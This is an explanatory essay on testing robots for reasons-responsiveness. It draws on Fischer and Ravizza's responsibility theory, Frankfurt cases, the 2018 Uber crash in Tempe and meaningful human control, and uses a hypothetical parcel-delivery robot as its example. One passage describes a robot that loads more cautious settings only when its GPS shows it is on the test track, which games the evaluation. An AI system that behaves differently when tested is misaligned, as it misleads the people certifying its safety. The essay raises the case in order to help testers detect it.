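# Testing whether a robot's decision mechanism responds to reasons

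## What it means for a robot's decision mechanism to respond to reasons

The process that leads to an action is reasons-responsive if, in situations somewhat different from the actual one, it would detect good reasons to act differently and would act on them. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, made this property a condition of moral responsibility. They had human beings in mind, but an engineer can test a robot for the same property by leaving the process alone, changing the situation and watching whether the action changes too.

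A robot's decision mechanism is the process that actually produced its action. A sufficient reason is a fact that is enough to make a different action the right one, such as a child standing in front of the wheels. To respond to that reason, the mechanism has to recognise the fact, which philosophers call receptivity, and then turn that recognition into movement, which they call reactivity. A machine can fail at either step, and in a fatal road accident in 2018 both failures occurred within six seconds.

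### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk (KPBS, 2019). The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which was driving at the time. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline outlined below.

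| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, by turns standing still and travelling along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Drove on |
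| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Declared an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator, who had been looking down for most of that time, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

For about four seconds, then, the sensors had picked up a person walking into the car's path, but the software found nothing that called for a response. Two features of the design explain this. Whenever the label on an object changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, motionless object. The software also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It might still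 have worked out her path from her speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label, but it never did label her a pedestrian. This was a failure of receptivity, because the reason to respond was recognisable. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had detected an object in its path and classed the situation as an emergency, but it still did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", for hazards that demanded very hard braking, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would alert the operator and slow down gently. The system recognised a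 reason to brake but did not act on it in time, which is a failure of reactivity.

A bicycle on a collision course is reason enough to brake, so it hardly matters to that decision if the system, which classified her as a bicycle, had still not recognised the real reason. A better objection is that the second failure resulted from the first. By the time the system declared an emergency, no braking within its limits would have avoided the collision, but hard braking would still have reduced the impact speed, and the design ruled it out.

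The crash is poor evidence about today's driverless cars, but it remains useful because we can use its log to distinguish the two kinds of failure to within a tenth of a second. It was the first death in the United States to involve a self-driving vehicle, as Fox Business reported in *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019). Uber took its cars off public roads the next day. By the time it resumed testing that December, it had removed the one-second delay and changed the software to allow for people crossing between junctions and to keep an object's track when its label changed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

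### Why the mechanism and not the ability to do otherwise

Many people think that we are responsible only for what we could have avoided. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked this view, known as the principle of alternative possibilities, with a type of example that now bears his name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a version close to the original. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Jones to shoot Smith, but would prefer Jones to do it unprompted. He has secretly arranged to detect any sign of hesitation and, if he finds one, to manipulate Jones into shooting. Jones does not hesitate and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes.

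Jones seems to be responsible for the shooting, even though he could not have avoided it with Black in the background. If so, responsibility does not depend on the ability to do otherwise. Not all philosophers accept this. The literature on such cases is enormous, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy neither side has clearly won.

Fischer and Ravizza accept the verdict on Jones and base it on the process that led to the shot. Jones deliberated in the ordinary way while Black's equipment stood idle. If Jones had learned that Smith never did him the wrong he was avenging, the same deliberation might have led him to put down the gun. Black would then have stepped in and made him fire, but through a different process. So with Black standing by, Jones will shoot whatever reasons he is given, but the mechanism that actually moved him may be quite sensitive to reasons. Testing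 that mechanism requires removing Black from the imagined scenario, which is fair because Black contributed nothing to what actually happened.

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses a car to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. A driver who turns right in a car that works properly has guidance control, because he actually steers the car, and regulative control, because he could have steered it somewhere else. Now suppose that, unknown to him, the steering has a fault that would send the car to the right whatever he tried. If he turns right exactly as before, he still has guidance control but not regulative control. Fischer argues that guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires.

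Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state the definition: an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. Ownership is a separate condition that concerns the agent's relation to the mechanism and its history. It is needed because a process secretly implanted in a person's brain could also respond to reasons. Reasons-responsiveness is the condition that a test can assess.

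The shift from agent to mechanism suits robots rather well. A program that uses no random numbers will, in principle, give the same output whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same input. Asking whether it could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances therefore teaches us nothing, and it is much more informative to ask what it would have done in different circumstances. A remote operator who would halt a delivery robot before it hit anyone plays the same role as Black, so a tester who wants to learn about the robot's own mechanism has to leave the operator out. It is difficult to say exactly where the mechanism begins and ends, and how much of it may change before it becomes a different one.

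### What a possible scenario is

The definitions of reasons-responsiveness all rely on possible scenarios, which philosophers often call "possible worlds". A possible scenario is a way things could have gone, with enough detail for us to ask what would have happened. For example, someone who says they would have taken the bus if it had rained is making a claim about a possible scenario. We don't need to believe that these scenarios exist somewhere. We use them to describe the actual thing, much as calling a glass fragile describes an intact glass by what would happen if someone dropped it. On Fischer's account, scenarios that never happened are relevant because they help to specify what the actual process was like, and it doesn't matter whether the agent could have brought them about.

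With human beings, we can mostly only reason about such cases, because we cannot put Jones back in the same frame of mind and give him different news. With a robot, a tester can often do the equivalent by restaging the scene on a test track, building it in a simulator, or feeding the software an edited recording from its own sensors. The most useful scenarios are nearby ones, which differ from the actual situation in a few specified respects, so that only a few things could have caused any change in the output.

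### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

The most demanding standard is strong reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism meets it if, in every possible scenario in which it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. Not recognising the reason is a failure of receptivity. Recognising it but not choosing accordingly, or not acting on the choice, is a failure of reactivity.

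*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that compares the theory with research on autism, uses the example of a shoplifter to show why strong responsiveness is too demanding a requirement for responsibility. The shoplifter wants to steal something, though the desire is not overwhelming, and he steals it despite knowing that stealing is wrong. His mechanism is not strongly responsive, because he recognised a sufficient reason not to steal and did not act on it. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, we would have to excuse him and everyone else who knowingly did wrong out of weakness.

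Weak reasons-responsiveness is at the other extreme. It requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise. The weak-willed shoplifter now qualifies, since he would presumably have left the goods alone if a policeman had been in the aisle. But so does a shoplifter who can resist stealing in only one scenario, where a moody teenager is reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door and the shoplifter takes that as a reason not to steal. Few of us would hold him responsible on the basis of that one scenario. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

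Their solution is a version in between, moderate reasons-responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. In Todd and Tognazzini's formulation, the mechanism must be at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral.

Regular receptivity has two parts. First, there must be possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Second, these scenarios must form an understandable pattern. Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. If it had cost $5 million, you would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy, so you have some receptivity. But if you would not have recognised this at $6 million, your recognition at $5 million looks like a fluke. Todd and Tognazzini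 conclude that you are then not responsible even for buying the ticket at $50, unless you have some story that makes sense of the gap.

Such a buyer does not see how reasons fit together, and in particular that accepting one reason as sufficient commits him to accepting a stronger one. Fischer and Ravizza propose an imaginary interview to check for this understanding. An outsider asks the agent about actual and hypothetical cases and tries to make sense of the answers in light of the agent's own preferences, values and beliefs. An eccentric can pass, but someone whose answers have lost all contact with reality cannot, because the pattern must also be minimally grounded in the facts. Everybody makes some mistakes, and how much regularity to demand remains a matter of judgement. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it makes it difficult to set a pass mark for a test.

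Weak reactivity requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The theory holds that one is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. This gives the right verdict on both shoplifters. The weak-willed one is responsible because he recognises reasons in a sensible pattern and would act on some of them, whereas the one who depends on the teenager fails on receptivity. The claim that reactivity is all of a piece is contentious. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, defended it against the philosopher Alfred Mele, although Fischer has since allowed that the theory could do without it.

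The claim looks doubtful for machines. Uber's software could brake for a hazard it had recognised, provided that the braking required stayed within set limits. In Tempe the required braking exceeded those limits, and a rule in the program blocked the reaction. Its programmers had thus made the software react to some recognised hazards but not others. One could save the claim by treating the software after the emergency declaration as a different mechanism from the software before it, but that seems too large a concession. A tester would be safer checking a robot's reactivity over a range of scenarios, just as one checks its receptivity.

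### The definitions as a test

In an invented example, a wheeled robot delivers parcels along the pavement. It must reach the right address and give way to people along the route. Its cameras feed a policy, a function from what the robot senses to what it does, which here is a trained neural network. One morning the pavement is clear, a woman is standing well back in a doorway, and the robot drives on.

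The mechanism f takes the actual situation x and produces the robot's output f(x), which here is "drive on". The tester edits x to get a nearby scenario x′, runs the same f on it, and compares f(x′) with the expected response E(x′), the set of one or more acceptable outputs that the tester wrote down beforehand. The robot gets the scenario right if f(x′) is in E(x′).

Edits can be relevant or irrelevant. If the woman steps out two metres ahead of the robot, the edit is relevant because it adds a reason. E(x′) might then contain "stop" and "slow down and leave her room", and the output should change with it. If she stays in the doorway but her coat is now red, the reasons stay the same, so the edit is irrelevant and the robot should still drive on.

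Now let S be the set of scenarios in which f operates and there is sufficient reason to do something other than f(x). The first two definitions translate directly:

- f is strongly reasons-responsive if f(x′) is in E(x′) for every x′ in S.
- f is weakly reasons-responsive if f(x′) is in E(x′) for at least one x′ in S, and the reason is what makes the difference.

The moderate version has separate conditions for recognition and action, so we write f(x) = a(r(x)), where r is the recognising step and a is the acting step. Then f is moderately reasons-responsive if r identifies the sufficient reason in a range of scenarios from S that form an understandable pattern, and a turns that reason into an output in E(x′) in at least one of them. A parcel robot that gives way to one pedestrian but drives on when two walk abreast has the same defect as the buyer who refuses to pay $5 million but pays $6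 million.

An input-output test measures f but does not reveal r or a. If the robot runs into the woman, the tester cannot tell from that alone whether it failed to register her or registered her but failed to stop. The NTSB could distinguish these failures in Tempe only because Uber's system recorded its classifications and plans.

The philosophers' definitions deal only with scenarios in which there is a reason to do otherwise, but the test also needs irrelevant changes because the agent must act for that reason. A robot that halts at any change in its camera image will halt when the woman steps out, and on that evidence alone it looks responsive. It will also halt for the red coat, which shows that it isn't responding to the reason for stopping. A test that rewarded caution alone would push designers towards needless braking, which Uber had feared when it built in the one-second delay.

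Two simulations that the NTSB describes come close to this test, which requires keeping the software that was driving that night (f) and changing the circumstances (x). Volvo simulated its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its system was driving, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This simulation changed x, but it used Volvo's f instead of Uber's. Uber kept the circumstances of the crash and replaced the software with a version from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision. Both results bear on whether better engineering could have saved her life, but we can't learn from either how the original software would have behaved if she had been on a crosswalk, say, or had been walking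 without a bicycle.

People may want such a test for different purposes. One is to judge whether the robot itself could bear any responsibility, which depends on ownership as well as responsiveness. Another is to check human control, meaning that the robot's behaviour follows the reasons of the people supposed to be in charge of it. Most manufacturers will simply want to check that the robot is safe. The same test runs may serve all of these purposes, but each purpose needs its own standard. Moderate responsiveness was deliberately made lenient so that the weak-willed shoplifter would still count as responsible. A parcel robot that recognised people in a sensible pattern but stopped for only some of them could meet that standard, yet it would be too dangerous to allow on a pavement.

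## Deciding what counts as the same mechanism

A tester who wants to keep the mechanism fixed must first say what the mechanism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the narrower set of a person's features that actually caused the action. This description is easy to apply to Jones and Black, since ordinary deliberation is plainly a different process from a device that controls someone's brain. It is harder to apply to a robot, because many parts of its software could each count as the process behind an action.

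### Mechanisms or agents

The philosopher Michael McKenna argued in 2013 that there is no principled way to tell mechanisms apart, because any working system is made up of smaller ones. Suppose a camera uses one subsystem in bright light and another in dim light, and it has just taken a picture in sunshine. If we hold only the bright-light subsystem fixed, the mechanism behind the picture is not sensitive to light, because that subsystem works only in bright light. If we also include the dim-light subsystem, the mechanism is sensitive to light, but we are then holding more or less the whole camera fixed. McKenna thinks the same problem arises with people, because a narrowly defined mechanism responds to too few reasons to support responsibility, while a broadly defined one does everything the person does.

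McKenna proposes asking whether the agent, rather than the mechanism, responds to reasons. The obvious difficulty is that Black's presence guarantees that Jones will shoot, no matter what reasons Jones has. Carl Ginet suggested in *Working with Fischer and Ravizza's Account of Moral Responsibility* (2006) that we consider only the dispositions the agent actually had and ignore those he would have acquired if Black had stepped in. With his actual dispositions, Jones would have put down the gun for a good enough reason. Fischer, in *Free Will Revolution Continued*, called this a very nice suggestion but doubted that it solves the problem. We would still need criteria for separating the agent as he actually was from the agent as he would have been, and those may be just as hard to find as criteria for what counts as the same mechanism.

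Fischer and Ravizza had already admitted that they had no worked-out theory for telling mechanisms apart. The philosopher Michael Bratman had asked them about Judith, a peaceful woman who attacks a friend after scientists secretly implant in her a strong but resistible desire to be violent. Fischer and Ravizza want to say that a "manipulation mechanism" produced the attack, and Bratman wanted to know what exactly that mechanism is. They replied that they sort mechanisms in ways that seem natural, and they invite readers to check that they do so consistently. They think it is clear enough that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs someone has implanted.

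This is a fair answer for extreme cases such as Judith's, but it doesn't resolve the camera case. McKenna has sketched a standard of sameness based on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions as showing good or ill will, but it is doubtful that a parcel robot has any will to interpret. Others see no need for the distinction. According to *Mechanisms that respond to reasons* (2012), people themselves are the mechanisms, so each person is one mechanism. Carolina Sartorio, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, explains responsibility by the actual causes of an action and counts the absence of reasons to do otherwise among them. On her account, the parcel robot drove on partly because nobody stood in its way. A tester who wanted to confirm that would probably still put somebody there.

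Even without a general rule, an engineer can take a useful habit from Fischer and Ravizza's reply. The tester can choose what to call the mechanism, but should do so before the first run and keep the same choice in every scenario. Otherwise it is too easy to blame each failure on a different mechanism.

### What a frozen program settles

Engineers can store an exact copy of a robot's decision mechanism, which nobody can do with Jones's. They save the code, the weights of the neural network and all the settings, and compute a checksum, a short string that will almost certainly differ if any bit of the files does. Two laboratories with matching checksums have the same program. Engineers should also save the contents of the robot's memory, because a program that tracks moving objects may respond differently to the same image depending on what it registered a second earlier.

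Matching checksums are enough to show that two programs are the same, but programs with different checksums can still behave the same way. Correcting a spelling mistake in the robot's log messages, for example, changes the checksum but not the driving. A more serious problem is that an unchanged program may run quite different parts of its code in different situations, which makes McKenna's camera example relevant again.

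Suppose the parcel robot has two controllers. The day controller d uses ordinary cameras. When the light falls below a set level, the software switches to a night controller n, which uses a thermal camera and which another team built. The whole program is then

f(x) = d(x) in daylight, and f(x) = n(x) after dark.

The robot drove on along a clear pavement in the morning, so d produced that action. The tester then stages the same street at dusk, the woman steps out, and n stops the robot. If the mechanism being tested is f, the robot has responded to a sufficient reason. If it is d, the scenario falls outside the set S of relevant scenarios because d was not operating, so the stop is not evidence about d either way. The difference matters if d is bad at recognising people, because a tester who pooled the day and night runs might give a good score to a robot that is dangerous whenever d is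 operating.

The mechanism has to include the points where a reason could have changed the computer's path through the code. If we always chose the narrowest part that ran, we would end up with the exact path the computer took that morning, including the step "no person ahead, so drive on". No reason could change the output while that step stays fixed, so the robot could never pass the test.

For the parcel robot, a sensible convention is to treat d and n as separate mechanisms and score them separately, because they have different sensors and designs, and dusk is not itself a reason to give way to anybody. But when the reason itself causes a handover, the routine that takes over should count as part of the same mechanism. Suppose the daytime software checks every image for people and passes control to a special routine when it finds one. That check also ran on the clear morning, and the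 handover is how the software responds. Separating the routine from the mechanism would remove the response that the tester is looking for.

Holding the program fixed also draws a different line from Fischer and Ravizza's. If a vandal feeds the network a forged picture of an empty pavement, an engineer will normally call this a new input to the same f. By the standard Fischer and Ravizza apply to Judith, forging a crucial input might well make it a different mechanism, even though the program is unchanged.

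### Where to draw the boundary

The tester must also decide how much of the robot to count as part of the mechanism. Common choices are the trained network alone, all the software on board, or the software together with its sensors and any remote operator. The choice can reverse the test's result.

Suppose the parcel robot's planner is the trained network, and the robot also has an emergency-stop layer, a short program that reads a laser scanner and halts the robot if anything comes within a metre. The woman steps out as before, but she is carrying a large cardboard box, and the network has never learned to recognise a person behind a box. This particular robot also has mud on its scanner. The expected response is to stop, or to slow down and leave her room.

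| What counts as the mechanism | What the tester supplies | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | A camera image | The network outputs "drive on" | Fail |
| All on-board software | The image and readings from a clean scanner | The network outputs "drive on", but the emergency-stop layer halts the robot | Pass |
| The software and this robot's sensors | The real scene | The muddy scanner registers nothing, and the robot drives on | Fail |
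| The same with a remote operator | The real scene, with the operator watching | The operator halts the robot | Pass |

Moving the boundary also changes what counts as an edit to the situation. Someone testing the software can treat mud on the scanner as a change to the input and try muddy readings as another scenario. But if the whole robot is being tested, the mud is part of the mechanism, and the tester has to leave it in place. Two testers could therefore agree on every physical fact about the robot and still disagree about whether they had changed x or f.

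The right boundary depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to repair the network needs the result for the network alone, because a pass by the complete robot would hide the fault. A city deciding whether to allow the robots on its pavements should consider the robot together with the mud on it and its operator, including how often the operator is looking elsewhere. If the question is whether the robot itself responds to reasons, the on-board software is the natural starting point, but that choice raises a problem about the emergency-stop layer.

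### Overrides that stayed idle

Both passes in the table happened because something overruled the network. On the original clear morning, neither the layer nor the operator overruled it. *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (Fischer 2012) defends an "actual-sequence" model, on which an operator who never touched the controls was no more part of the mechanism than Black was.

A tester can check whether a component was idle by removing it and running the original situation again. Without the operator, the robot drives on as before. The same is true of the emergency-stop layer if all it can do is interrupt. But in some safety systems, the motors receive power only while the layer keeps sending an all-clear signal. Without that kind of layer, the robot would not have moved, so the layer helped produce the action. Two robots could therefore behave identically in every scenario, yet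 the layer would belong to the mechanism in only one of them because of the wiring. That is tolerable if we are asking what produced a particular action, but the test would be a very poor basis for a safety certificate.

The removal check also goes too far if the tester applies it to everything. The brakes did nothing on the clear morning either, but a robot without brakes cannot respond to any reason to stop. Two cases that Fischer discusses in *Free Will Revolution Continued* help set a limit. John sees a child drowning, believes that he could easily save her, and walks on. In one version, unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him if he had jumped in. In the other, the sharks are in a pen, and a man would release them if John jumped. Fischer and Ravizza argued that John is responsible for not saving the child only when the sharks are in the pen. They hold the actual conditions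 fixed, including any sharks already in the water, and disregard whatever his jump would have set off. Ginet rejects the distinction and thinks John is no more responsible in one version than in the other.

If we follow Fischer and Ravizza, we keep worn tyres and working brakes in the test, because they were there all along, and leave out the operator's intervention. The emergency-stop layer is harder to classify. It was installed and running that morning, like the sharks in the water, but only the woman's appearance would have triggered it to halt the robot. We could treat the layer as an intervener outside the planner, like Black, or as part of the robot's own caution, and I can see no causal fact that would decide between them. It is better to run the scenarios twice, once with the layer on and once with it off, and publish both results.

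When the layer halts the robot, it has produced the action, so the tester should keep the layer fixed and vary the scene. If the layer also halts the robot when a plastic bag drifts past the scanner, it responds to objects at close range, whether or not they are people.

Frankfurt cases belong to a wider class that Fischer describes, in which an object's dispositions would change strangely with its circumstances. Such changes are easy to program. A robot might load more cautious settings whenever its GPS places it on the manufacturer's test track. The tester would then get excellent results from a mechanism that never runs on a public street, and could detect the switch only from a log of the active settings, not from a checksum of the whole program.

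### Chance and learning

Some policies pick their outputs at random from weighted options, and small timing differences between a robot's processors can have a similar effect. The theory can still apply to such a robot, since Fischer argues that responsibility is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. The tester then holds fixed a probability distribution, P(y | x), which gives the probability that the mechanism produces output y in situation x. The test compares P(stop | x), when the pavement is clear, with P(stop | x′), when the woman steps out.

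This takes many runs. If the robot stops in 190 of 200 runs with the woman in front of it and in 10 of 200 without her, the reason has raised the frequency of stopping from 5% to 95%. The runs without her are needed because a robot that stopped at random 95% of the time would do just as well in the runs with her. If the probability of failure is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

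Fixing the seed, the number that starts the computer's random sequence, makes a run repeatable and faults easier to find. Repeated runs are still needed. A different scene can change the order in which the program draws its random numbers, so the same step may get a different number even when the seed is the same.

Learning raises a harder problem, because a robot that updates its network overnight is running a different policy by morning. To judge what it did on Monday, the tester should switch learning off and restore Monday's copy before every run. If the robot learns during the test, it may learn to stop after twenty scenes of people stepping out, and its success in the last scene would be little evidence of how it would have acted before the test.

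Alternatively, the tester can treat the learning process as the mechanism. Its input is then a history of experience h, its output is a policy L(h), and the tester asks whether different experience would have led to suitably different policies. That is a reasonable question to ask of the company that trains the robot, but it concerns how the robot came to be as it is. A learning process with a good record may still have produced a bad policy on Monday.

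### A test that lets the policy change

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, deliberately lets the policy vary. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems whose outputs are moved by reasons. An agent chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants, so its policy should adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. The paper uses this adaptation to identify agents.

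Discovering Agents uses the example of a mouse that is after some cheese on ground that may be icy. The mouse's decision affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The paper adds a "mechanism node" for whatever governs each step: the mouse's policy, the iciness of the ground and the distribution of the cheese. "Mechanism" therefore covers parts of the environment as well as the process that produces the action. The paper then examines which of these nodes influence the policy, and whether they would still do so if later links in the chain were removed. More ice may lead the mouse to adopt a different policy, but it would not if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it gets the cheese. The mouse would still adapt to where the cheese lies even if getting it had no further effect, which marks the cheese as its goal.

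Suppose the delivery company fits the parcel robot with tyres that double its stopping distance. A frozen network still gives the same outputs for the same images, so its policy does not adapt, and by this definition the network alone is not an agent. If we include the training process and the company retrains the network with the new tyres fitted, the policy may well change. The frozen network could still have passed a reasons-responsiveness test on the old tyres by stopping for people and ignoring red coats. Conversely, a robot that retrains itself every night to deliver parcels faster might adapt to new tyres, routes and kerbs, and so count as an agent, without ever learning to give way to pedestrians.

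## Listing the reasons the robot should respond to

Once the mechanism is fixed, it is better to list the reasons the robot should respond to before writing the expected responses. A tester who writes that the parcel robot should stop for the woman but ignore the colour of her coat has already decided that her presence is a reason and the colour is not. Engineers make such decisions whenever they write a test, usually without saying so. If the reasons are listed, other people can dispute them and the tester can apply the same list to new scenarios.

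### Detecting something and treating it as a reason

Suppose the parcel robot labels everything in its camera image correctly, and its planner then steers round every labelled object with 20 centimetres to spare. That is enough room for a bollard but not for a frail man with a stick. The robot has detected the man, but the fact that he is a frail man makes no difference to what it does. To be receptive to that fact as a reason, the robot must also weigh it for or against its options, and in the right direction. A tester can check for this by putting first the bollard and then the man in the same spot, because the acceptable outputs differ between the two.

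A system can also give the right output because of the wrong fact. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a "wolf". The paper's military example is a British naval defence system in the Falklands War that reportedly classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly. Allies used that type of missile, but Argentina had fired this one. The system responded to the missile's make and not to the fact that mattered to the commanders, which was who had launched it.

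These errors affect how the tester should word the list. "A tall object is moving towards the path" might fit every pedestrian in the training data, but it leaves out a toddler and a man who has fallen over. The tester should list the fact that matters, which is that a person is there, even if that is harder for the robot to detect.

### The tracking condition

The wolf and the missile illustrate a theory of meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Supporters of the idea wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use force and morally responsible for them. The phrase became popular before anybody had worked out what it required. A person's presence is not enough if, for example, her job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

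Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and see that others may justifiably blame them for its effects.

Tracing adapts Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, and tracking adapts their reasons-responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to the machines through which people act, so that a weapon or a car becomes part of how its users and designers carry out their decisions. They then restate responsiveness using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

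Nozick's theory deals with cases like the following. You are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You go to make coffee, come back to see Federer serving at match point, and switch off, convinced that he is the champion. He does win. But rain had interrupted the match while you were in the kitchen, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final between the same players. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, yet you would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick concludes that you did not know it, because knowledge has to follow the truth across different possible situations. Applied to a system M and a fact P, such as the presence of children at a target, this gives two requirements:

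- If P were false, M would not register P.
- If P were true, M would register P.

A tester can check both requirements by building the scenarios. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that real systems will meet these requirements only up to some threshold of reliability, which people have to set for each purpose. The system must also follow the reasons of the relevant people. If the children's presence would lead the commander to call off the attack, the weapon must act differently when it detects them.

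On this theory, the reasons belong to people, not to the robot. When Jones deliberates about shooting Smith, the reasons are his own and he has to appreciate them. A parcel robot only has to behave as the reasons of the people concerned require. It doesn't have to understand why it matters that the woman doesn't get hurt, or have any general capacity for moral understanding.

The theory does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of designers, users, legislators or others, depending on the case, and they may be bad reasons. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this weapon satisfies the tracking condition, because it responds to the reasons of the person who deployed it. So a tester who wrote only "the robot should follow the relevant human reasons" would have ruled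 out very little.

If the reasons are located in people, the tester can vary what people have decided as well as the facts in the street. For instance, the tester can suppose that the council has closed a street to robots during school hours. With the program frozen, that decision can affect the robot only through an input such as an updated map. If the company would have to retrain the network to make the robot respond to the closure, the frozen network is not tracking the council's reasons, though the company may be.

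One way to find out whose reasons matter is to ask experts. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency and comfort, and linked each to the people concerned, such as lawmakers, passengers, other road users or the local community. They also separated the behaviour an expert recommended, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it, such as protecting people who are easily hurt. A tester should do the same, because a list of behaviours gives no guidance when two of them conflict. The interviews are a good source of candidate reasons,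 but experts may overlook some that a wheelchair user would mention.

### Facts or states of mind

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that work on meaningful human control has often used the word "reason" in the wrong sense. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts, usually understood as a belief combined with a desire. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Even if she is right about the weather, she could be mistaken about what it gives her reason to do.

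Several researchers had defined the reasons that a system should track as intentions, plans or anything else that motivates behaviour. Veluwenkamp replies that the theory gets much of its appeal from accounts of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which only make sense if they concern normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving has strong motivating reasons and acts on them, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to good reasons to stop. A system that tracked its users' mistaken intentions would have a similar defect.

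Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that tracking only normative reasons is sometimes improper. A self-driving car should presumably refuse to help its passenger take revenge by running over a neighbour's flower bed. But if a gambling addict asks the car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it is far from clear that the car should refuse, even though his decision is terrible. One reply is that people's right to choose their own destination is itself a strong normative reason. Another is to limit in advance which reasons the system considers, so that the car is forbidden to drive onto lawns but does not evaluate where its passenger wants to go. The parcel robot could use the same kind of limit, since it should not judge whether customers need what they ordered.

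Veluwenkamp's point means that the tester should list facts, such as "the parcel contains medicine that the customer needs by noon", which may justify hurrying, rather than states of mind, such as "the customer is impatient". Sensors cannot detect every fact. The robot cannot be expected to detect a child hiding behind a parked van, but it can detect that the van blocks its view. The blocked view is also a reason to slow down, and the tester can fairly require the robot to respond to it.

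#### Does a reason belong to a particular person?

Veluwenkamp then argues that the theory runs into trouble once it is about normative reasons. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they hold for one person because of who that person is. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, that reason is mine and not yours. If I should visit her because it would create a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could create as much happiness has a reason just as strong. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. The argument has three premises:

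1. A theory of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

The third premise holds because an agent-neutral reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer, so we can't learn which of them was in control from the fact that a car responds to it. The theory therefore requires at least some reasons to be agent-relative rather than agent-neutral, which is awkward for a design standard that utilitarians are supposed to be able to use.

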